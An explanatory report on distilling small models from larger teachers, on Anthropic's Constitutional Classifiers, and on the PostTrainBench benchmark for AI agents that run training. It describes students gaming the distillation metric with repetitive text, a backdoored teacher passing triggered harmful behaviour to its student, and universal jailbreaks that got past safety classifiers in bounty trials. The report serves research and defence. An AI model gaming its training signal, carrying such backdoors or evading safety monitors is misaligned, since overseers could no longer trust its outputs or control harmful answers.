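Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got hardly any penalty, because it followed naturally from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole answer one bad score, without showing where it went wrong.

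On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so in practice a developer usually needs white-box access to the teacher. The online shop could fine-tune its student on answers from a closed commercial model, if the terms allowed it, but it would probably need an open model as the teacher for on-policy distillation.

### What Qwen3's developers saved

Qwen3 is a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025. The Qwen team distilled six lightweight versions, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, from two larger ones. The team first used off-policy distillation, then had the students write their own answers and match the teacher's probabilities. To measure the benefit of the second phase, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first phase and continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and coding problems.

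| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. At the previous section's price of $8 an hour for a rented H100, reinforcement learning would have cost about $143,000 and on-policy distillation about $14,400.

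Those hours don't include the compute Alibaba used to train the teacher. The larger Qwen3 models went through a four-stage process that included two rounds of reinforcement learning. The 8B model could learn with little compute because Alibaba had already developed the ability in the teacher. The comparison is good evidence that copying an ability takes less compute than developing it again in each small model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

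The team also argues that distillation helps a student solve new kinds of problem, while reinforcement learning does not. Its evidence is the share of problems that the student solves at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024 this was 90.0% before the second phase, 90.0% after reinforcement learning and 93.3% after on-policy distillation. The exam has 30 questions, so the gain is one question, from 27 to 28. The gain on AIME 2025 was also one question, which is little evidence for a general claim.

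The finished Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 73.8 on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek's 32B student. On-policy distillation may have helped, but the Qwen3 student also started from a newer base model, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

### A replication and its assumptions

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own software. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems with answers written by QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model, and the resulting model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts.

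The company estimates that this was 9 to 30 times cheaper than continuing to fine-tune. The estimate relies on extrapolation, because the company never ran the longer fine-tuning. Over the first 400,000 examples, each doubling of the data added about the same number of points, so the company concluded that reaching 70% would take about 2 million examples.

The calculation counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The extra fine-tuning would take about 1,500 billion billion operations to train the student and another 3,400 billion billion for the teacher to write the examples. On-policy distillation took 82 billion billion for the student and 84 billion billion for the teacher, a total of 166 billion billion. The extra fine-tuning would therefore take about 9 times as many operations as on-policy distillation if the teacher's examples already exist, and about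 30 times as many if they have to be generated.

The estimate assumes that the curve would have continued as before. If it had flattened, the saving would be larger. But a better teacher could also have made fine-tuning more effective. Thinking Machines itself points out that DeepSeek brought another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 86% with off-policy distillation, though DeepSeek didn't say how many prompts that took.

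Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B, which gave slightly better results, as the teacher, but counted the operations that Qwen3-32B would have needed. This makes the estimate more cautious, since an 8B teacher needs only about a quarter of the computation. Counting the 8B teacher's operations would raise the saving to roughly 15 to 48 times on the same baseline. The student was a base model and the teacher was the finished version of the same model, so the experiment didn't involve a large model teaching a small one. Alibaba had, however, distilled that teacher from larger models.

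### Can a student cheat its teacher?

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. That follows from the definition, but the teacher can also assign high probability to bad answers.

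In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving further from the truth. To measure this, they treated a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, as the source of correct answers. A smaller teacher learned from the oracle, and a student learned from the teacher. The researchers then used prompts kept out of training to measure how far the student was from both the teacher and the oracle.

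When a student was trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of its teacher's answers in a news summarisation task, it first moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle model, then kept approaching the teacher while drifting away from the oracle. The student also became more like the teacher on new prompts, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model does well only on its training examples.

Tiapkin and colleagues found no teacher hacking when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers throughout training. More varied prompts and a larger fixed set of answers also reduced it. These results partly support Thinking Machines, because on-policy distillation always uses fresh answers. But the students and teachers had at most 800 million parameters, and tasks such as summarising and translation need far shorter answers than a hard mathematics problem.

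Later experiments with reasoning models did show that a student can score well by writing useless, repetitive text. If a text has already repeated the same sentence 16 times, almost any language model, including a good teacher, will predict it again. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that 16 repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold, which means their probabilities agreed almost perfectly.

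*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that ended up in this state. The student reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens in 99.4% of its answers, and 38% of its answers were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. A developer who checked only accuracy might have missed the problem, because the student's accuracy on three years of AIME questions rose by 5.2 points.

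Matching a teacher closely can also make a student unsafe. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes an attack in which a sabotaged teacher passed on harmful behaviour that appeared only after a trigger. When the trigger was absent, the student got better at refusing harmful requests. Reverse KL is therefore unhackable only in the narrow sense that Thinking Machines gives the word, and developers still need to check the finished answers for correctness, length and repetition.

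### When the teacher's own training counts

The savings described so far leave out the cost of training the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, examines what happens when that cost is included. The paper covers pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. It provides a formula that predicts a student's performance from the computing budget and how developers divide it between student and teacher.

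If a suitable teacher already exists, or a new one will train many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing. That amount increases with the size of the student. Beyond it, ordinary training does at least as well, much as Liu and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training if a developer needs only one student and would have to train a teacher for it.

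A teacher trained only for distillation has to save enough computation across its students to make up for its own training, just as the shop's small model has to recover its fixed cost across requests. In the Qwen3 comparison, on-policy distillation saved 16,120 GPU hours on one student. If the team had spent 80,000 GPU hours on a teacher for that purpose alone, it would have had to train five such students to save that many hours. Alibaba made six lightweight models and also released the teachers as products, so distillation was an obvious choice. The online shop pays toward a teacher's training only through the price of the teacher's outputs.

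### Merging specialists of the same size

In 2026, developers of the largest models also began using on-policy distillation to combine the skills of several models in one. According to Hugging Face, a model that learns several subjects in turn through reinforcement learning tends to get worse at the earlier ones. Many developers now make copies of one model, train each in a different subject, and use them all as teachers for a single student, usually of the same size. DeepSeek-V4 was an early example, and NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

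The South Korean company Upstage gives a detailed account in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters and learned from twelve specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. For each prompt, the student writes an answer and the relevant specialist scores it. Upstage calculates the reverse KL over all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary instead of only the token the student wrote. This takes more memory but removes the random variation from judging by a single token.

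Upstage adds no reward for correct answers, so the student needs to write only one answer to each prompt. With a reward, it would have to write a group of answers, as R1 did, for the software to compare. Upstage acknowledges that omitting the reward gives up a chance to surpass the specialists, but it aimed to match all twelve in one model.

Some developers don't think the student needs to write its own examples. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Duke University tested whether on-policy training was worth the resources it used. They compared two ways of merging specialists, on-policy distillation and fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and chose the training settings separately for each method.

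With the 8B model, both methods recovered between 97% and 99% of the specialists' gains over the original model. In one set of tasks, fine-tuning took 26 GPU hours and on-policy distillation took 383. In the other, they took 18 and 416. Generating the student's answers took most of the extra time. These totals exclude the time needed to generate the specialists' examples, which a developer does once and can reuse in several training runs.

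Xie and colleagues also reproduced four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation, three of which used a larger teacher. In their first attempts, on-policy distillation led fine-tuning by 6.7 to 12.3 points. After they improved the fine-tuning settings and kept only the teacher's successful answers, the lead fell to between 0.1 and 2.8 points. They chose some of these settings using the same tests on which they reported results, which can inflate scores. Still, changing the learning rate alone shifted the fine-tuning results in their main experiment by up to 11.3 points, more than many of the reported advantages of one distillation method over another.

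These findings make the Thinking Machines estimate less convincing as a general rule, because it compared on-policy distillation with a fine-tuning run that never took place. They do not apply to the Qwen team's tenfold saving, which came from a comparison with reinforcement learning.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, argue that Xie's team chose an easy case. Xie's specialists had learned through reinforcement learning alone, which tends to keep models close to the original. Liang's six specialists had also gone through large-scale fine-tuning and had moved further from the original model. Fine-tuning on their correct answers recovered only 10.7% of their gains, and a basic form of on-policy distillation recovered 30.0%.

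Liang's team recovered 97.0% with a more elaborate method. They set the student's starting weights to an average of those of the original model and all six specialists. They chose mainly questions that a specialist could answer and the original model couldn't, and gave each specialist equal influence. They also used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher, to keep the student from losing abilities it already had.

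The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists averaged 73.7, only 3.6 points above the original model's 70.1, and the elaborate method beat basic on-policy distillation by 2.4 points. Scores in four of the six areas also relied on internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. The experiment still gives good reason to expect fine-tuning to work less well when the teacher and student have diverged.

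These specialists all come from the same base model, so they may also pass on traits that don't show in the text. A later section covers this possibility.

### Whether a larger teacher is better

Several results show that choosing the most capable teacher available can backfire. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. When they distilled it from its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained, as expected. When they used DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student as the teacher instead, the smaller model also fell back to about its old level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the improved model.

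The 1.5B and 7B models were both trained on R1's examples, so their reasoning patterns were very similar. The 7B model was better at using these patterns but had no new ones to pass on. On-policy distillation only replaced the student's newer patterns with the older ones. A different 7B teacher, trained with further reinforcement learning, considerably improved the original 1.5B student.

Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered and a way of reasoning that the student can follow. They measure the second condition by comparing the tokens to which the two models assign the highest probability at each point. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs and hardly changed in failed ones. Some of the failed setups succeeded when the researchers first fine-tuned the student on text generated by the teacher. Long answers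 remained a problem even then, because the teacher's scores became less reliable further into the answer.

Xie's team tested size more directly by training the same 1.7B-parameter student with 1.7B specialists and then with 8B specialists. One set of tasks covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other had three multi-step tasks for AI agents: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and database queries. The table shows how much of the specialists' gains the student recovered and its average change in points on tests outside the trained tasks.

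| Tasks and method | Recovered, 1.7B teachers | Recovered, 8B teachers | Other tests, 1.7B teachers | Other tests, 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, fine-tuning | 94.7% | 92.5% | −6.3 | −9.2 |
| Mixed, on-policy | 96.9% | 77.4% | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Agent, fine-tuning | 98.3% | 99.3% | −5.4 | −14.8 |
| Agent, on-policy | 96.8% | 73.3% | −2.1 | −3.3 |

With the larger teachers, on-policy distillation recovered a much smaller share of the gains. The students weren't necessarily worse, because the share depends on how much the teachers had gained. For example, if small teachers gained 30 points and large ones gained 40, recovering 97% of the first gain or 73% of the second would give the student about 29 points either way.

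Fine-tuning on the larger teachers' text recovered nearly all of their gains, but did much more damage to the student's other abilities. In the agent experiment, the student lost an average of 14.8 points on tests that included mathematics, following instructions and general knowledge. This is probably because the 8B models' answers were further from what the student would have written, so learning to reproduce them changed it more. On-policy training, which uses the student's own answers, changed its other abilities less.

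How much this matters depends on what the student is for. Becoming worse at mathematics is acceptable for the shop's complaint sorter but not for a general assistant. A company offering its student as a general assistant would also have to test for abilities that none of these experiments measured, such as refusing harmful requests.

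## Small safety classifiers trained by a larger model: Constitutional Classifiers

Companies train general assistants to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. A universal jailbreak works on nearly any question in a subject, so someone with no scientific training could use one to get help with every stage of making a chemical weapon. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, therefore uses small models called safety classifiers to read the large model's conversations and block requests and answers that look harmful.

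The task resembles sorting complaints among three desks, but with only two categories. However, real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so there is little training data, and some users deliberately try to get their requests misclassified.

### From written rules to a trained guard

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes up for the missing examples with synthetic data:

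1. Staff write a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution. It lists kinds of permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and kinds of forbidden content, such as purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model for this, one that it has trained to be useful but not to refuse. Another model discards any refusals that still turn up.
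3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The engineers add a pool of harmless requests from outside contractors.
5. They fine-tune language models on the mixture until these can tell the two kinds of content apart.

As on the Distil Labs platform, every example comes with its label. The rules on permitted content matter as much as those on forbidden content, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might block all chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier built in a similar way and pairs each forbidden behaviour with legitimate uses of the same subject, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims.

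The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as Claude wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off.

The second classifier was harder to train because each label covered a whole answer, and a harmful answer can open with several harmless sentences. Sharma and colleagues began by training the estimate at every token to match the label, then gradually switched to training the highest estimate so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the highest so far is 0.1, then 0.8, then 0.8 again. This matches how the guard works, since the software can't undo a decision to stop. They made the switch gradually because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights under the second method, which can make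 training unstable.

### What the 2025 version achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. About 183 active participants, competing for up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

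For a practical version, the researchers used training data from a large model to turn the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku into classifiers that guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also wrote many more rules on permitted content. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

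The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions, so it probably affects chemistry students more than other users.

The fall from 86% to 4.4% is impressive, but models wrote the attacks and graded the answers. The researchers kept some attack methods out of the training data, which makes the test fairer. But they also used their collection of attacks to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better than it should.

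The classifiers did less well in a public trial in February 2025, when Anthropic challenged anyone to get eight questions about chemical weapons past a version of Claude guarded by them. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions to find out.

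### Putting a cheaper classifier in front

Nearly all conversations are harmless, so a classifier that processes every one in full spends most of its computation on harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce this computation. The 2025 classifiers evaluated requests and answers separately, which left gaps where the harm was clear only from the two together. The researchers first introduced a single "exchange classifier" that evaluates both together, which closed many of these gaps but needed 50% more computation.

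The researchers then built a cascade. A cheap first classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. If c is the first classifier's cost as a fraction of the second's, and f is the share of traffic it passes on, then:

cost of the pair / cost of the second alone = c + f

The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The pair therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of what the second would cost if it read everything, and the first accounts for 77% of that. Halving the share of traffic passed on would lower the total only to 0.38, while halving the cost of the first classifier would lower it to 0.27.

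Cunningham and colleagues also give 77%, but their other figures don't quite fit this calculation. The new second classifier alone used a third as much compute as the earlier exchange classifier, and the whole cascade used 5.4 times less. The cascade therefore used 3/5.4, or 0.56, of the second classifier's compute. Both the 0.56 and the 77% would come out right if the first classifier used 0.43 as much compute as the second and passed on 13% of traffic, so "about a third" may be a generous rounding of 0.43.

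A cascade can also lose accuracy, because the second classifier never checks what the first lets through. If the first sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second blocks 95% of those, the pair blocks about 93%. The researchers therefore set the first classifier to send on anything faintly suspicious. A false alarm at that stage leads to one more check, which the user doesn't notice.

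### A first stage that is almost free

Since the first stage made up most of the bill, the final version replaces it with something far cheaper. While Claude reads and writes, its network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a stands for the activations, w and b are the values the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In the researchers' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

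The probe is also a student of a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which supplied its training labels as probabilities. But the plain yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. The probabilities likely help less here than with Hinton's digits because two categories leave only one wrong answer.

Each label still covers a whole exchange, and Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this differently from the 2025 team. They average the probe's score, z, over 16 tokens and then weight the loss at each position t:

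weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large one.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The researchers tested this for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

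The table compares the four designs. The first row is Anthropic's reconstruction of the 2025 system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
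| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive design, thus uses about 40 times as much computation as the final version, and the 2025 design uses about 29 times as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0, which is low enough to run it on all traffic.

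The final design refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's reconstruction of the older design. Anthropic describes a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, and the traffic and the guarded models also changed between measurements.

The evidence on security is also thinner. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have found 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average. If attempts are independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the final version may be no harder to break than the old one. The better results for all three newer designs make that less likely, although Anthropic also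 changed the questions and the prizes during testing.

In Anthropic's bounty programme, no single jailbreak got all eight questions answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the same experts tried the final version.

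### Checking the examples by debate

All of these classifiers depend on correctly labeled synthetic examples. Obvious cases are easy to label, but a model that tries to write a request that is only just forbidden may produce a permitted one. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) of Plurai describe a method for catching such mistakes. Their classifiers enforce a company's own policies, such as never disclosing where individual employees are.

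For each example, their software picks an aspect of the policy and a label, and a model writes a difficult example that fits both. A second copy of the model, the advocate, always defends the label. Two more copies act as judges, and the example goes into the training set only if both accept the label within two rounds. Otherwise the model rewrites the example to meet the judges' objections, or the software eventually discards it.

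Students trained on debated examples scored 85% on human-labelled tests, compared with 58% for those trained on unchecked examples and 53% for those trained on examples that a single model had written, criticised and revised. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model without an opponent tends to reinforce its first judgement, even when that judgement is wrong.

The next table shows accuracy on the human-labelled tests for GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model used for every role in the debate, and for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on 1,000 examples.

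| Policy | GPT-5-mini | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond correctly to repeated messages | 94% | 48% | 93% |
| Don't disclose employees' locations | 87% | 53% | 85% |
| Follow instructions in a research plan | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| Detect health advice | 73% | 60% | 85% |

The teacher matched or beat this student on three of the four policies, so the student's main advantages are speed and price. Each test had only 112 to 200 examples, so differences of a point or two are meaningless. The tests also contained ordinary cases, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to make the guard fail.

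Debate can catch a mistake by one copy of GPT-5-mini, but probably not a misreading that every copy shares. In the experiment on checking, the student scored 99% on synthetic test examples and 85% on the human-labelled ones, probably because the real cases included kinds that GPT-5-mini hadn't written. Wrong labels don't explain the gap, because a person had verified the labels of the synthetic examples.

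### Seventy-four generators and one family of checkers

Using more models can widen the range of examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes guards trained for AI agents, which can run code and use other software. For each of 185 kinds of risk, such as password theft, 74 open models wrote pairs of examples, one dangerous and one harmless but similarly worded. One request might be to delete a company's customer records and the other to delete a duplicate photo. Such pairs keep the student from treating the word "delete" as a sign of danger.

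A model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family then labelled each example independently, and the software dropped those where the two labels disagreed. After translation, a larger Qwen3.5 model checked everything again. This left about 1.2 million examples in 133 languages.

The team measured its students by F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of threats caught. On its own benchmark of user requests, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 97.0, compared with 84.8 for the best competing guard. On a benchmark adapted from five public datasets, the scores were 91.3 and 84.7, so the lead shrank from 12 points to less than 7. On the second benchmark, about one in seven of the student's alarms was false.

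The checkers were much less varied than the writers. The students and both models that checked their training data were Qwen3.5 models. Three of the seven models that voted on the test labels were Qwen models, including those two checkers. The vote also decided the labels on the benchmark made from public data, so that test is less independent than it looks. Li, Yi and colleagues warn that their results may be inflated because they built both the training data and the tests.

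### Whose idea of "unsafe"?

Even a large group of generators may share a definition of harm that differs from the customer's. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, a report from IBM, point out that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples produces content it was trained to treat as unsafe. Their example is a tourism assistant in a place where alcohol is illegal. Its policy forbids recipes containing alcohol, but few models would offer a recipe for beef in red wine as an example of unsafe content. A classifier trained on those models' examples might let the recipe through.

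IBM's software puts the policy into the prompt, including its lists of what an answer may and may not contain. IBM's Granite Guardian classifier then keeps only the requests it rates as unsafe under that policy.

For some risks, the open models that IBM used still had trouble writing any malicious examples. An earlier version of the software, which didn't use the policy, had produced harmless examples instead, without warning. The new version makes the shortage easier to notice, and the researchers responded by giving the generator more samples to imitate.

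Anthropic avoids part of this problem because its helpful-only model rarely refuses to write examples of forbidden content. A hospital or shop building its own classifier would usually have to use a model trained to refuse. Even a model that complies can still be wrong about which content is forbidden.

The rules can also be flawed. IBM had five specialists in law, security and AI review 102 draft policies, and they found so many duplicates and overlaps that they cut the list to 80. Another expert then rejected some of the remaining policies because the risks didn't need mitigating in that setting. This kind of review removes contradictions, but it can easily miss a danger that no reviewer has thought of.

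### When the guard is related to what it guards

Anthropic uses related models at almost every step. Claude helps write the examples, smaller Claude models learn from them, and the finished classifiers guard a larger Claude model. Claude also graded the answers in the public trial.

A classifier's weakness is more dangerous when the guarded model doesn't share it. If neither can read a rare language, the classifier will miss a harmful request in it, but the guarded model can't give a useful answer either. A small classifier guarding a large model always runs some risk of missing a harmful request that the large model can follow, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to fool. The probe should reduce the risk of such misses because it works from the guarded model's own activations.

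A shared mistake about what counts as harmful is more serious. If the rules leave out a dangerous procedure, nothing prompts the generator to write examples of it, and the classifier may never learn to block it. A test based on the same rules won't include it either, so the classifier can score very well despite the gap.

Shared mistakes also make two layers of protection less effective than they seem. Suppose the large model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the classifier misses only requests that the large model also fails to refuse, 5% get through.

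Cunningham and colleagues compared how different guards ranked the same jailbreak attempts, using about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The rankings from two separate classifiers were more similar than those from a probe and a classifier, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers tuned the combinations on the same exchanges they used for testing, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, a guard with a different design seems able to catch some attacks that another misses, even when both are trained on the same kind of data. A different design can't make up for a rule missing from the constitution.

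The public trial also showed how a grader related to the model being tested can interfere with the test. The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that correcting such errors would have changed only 0.26% of the results, and participants could run the grader again. Refusals are easy to notice, but if a grader and a classifier both treated a dangerous answer as harmless, nothing in the records would look unusual. A later section covers experiments that measured how much judge models favour models related to them.

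### What outside testers add

Outside testers don't have to start from the company's rules, and some know things its staff don't. Results seem to depend heavily on who does the testing, since the 2025 system and the two-stage cascade each held up well in one test and then failed against different attackers.

Governments have supplied some of these experts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the institutes found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. In-house tests had evidently missed a design flaw that more synthetic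 examples might not have fixed.

Outside experts can also help build a safety classifier. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment and then began developing protections with the company. Their specialist knowledge could fill gaps in the rules that a language model or its developers might miss.

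Anthropic can train a classifier against an attack once someone has found it. In July 2026, the company brought back its Fable 5 model with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls. Because the figure covers only one known technique, it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

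This kind of testing generally requires the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said the institute would reportedly get no access to new models from either company. Other outsiders may still have tested these models, and anyone with an account can try to break a released model. But such users don't get the deeper access that government testers have had, and they can start only after the model is in use.

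## AI agents that run the training themselves: PostTrainBench

In the cases so far, engineers chose the data, set up the training and decided when the student was good enough. A large model working as an AI agent can run commands, edit files and search the web, so it can now attempt all of this itself. The online shop could give an agent its customer complaints and access to a rented chip in the evening, and have a trained model the next morning.

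*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can train language models on their own. In each run, an agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise a base model's score on a given benchmark. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. The four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The seven benchmarks cover competition maths, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

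The agent may use any method, but it must not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation script or fine-tune any model except the one it was given.

An agent mostly trains the student on public datasets, so it is not always a teacher in the usual sense. Sometimes it also writes examples. For the health benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote questions as if from patients with headaches, then answered them.

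### One run

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. Before this training, the model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent searched the web for a suitable dataset and wrote a filter to remove examples containing any of more than 70 function names used in the test. It then started training on about 203,000 examples, far too many to finish in time. The job was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours.

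With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file, and the student then solved 28.7% of 150 test problems. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees.

Other agents worked similarly. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings, sometimes through ten versions of the same script.

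### What the agents achieved

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2%. The versions of the same four models that their makers had tuned averaged 51.1%. The average gives each benchmark a weight, which the researchers then scale so that the weights add up to 1:

weight = 1 / (makers' score − base model's score)

In effect, this measures the share of the makers' improvement that the agent recovered, with every benchmark counting equally. In function calling, for example, the makers gained 83.5 points over the base models and Opus 4.6 gained 74.4, or 89% of that. In competition maths, it recovered only 12%. The average over all seven benchmarks is 36%.

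| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples | After Opus 4.6's training | Makers' tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
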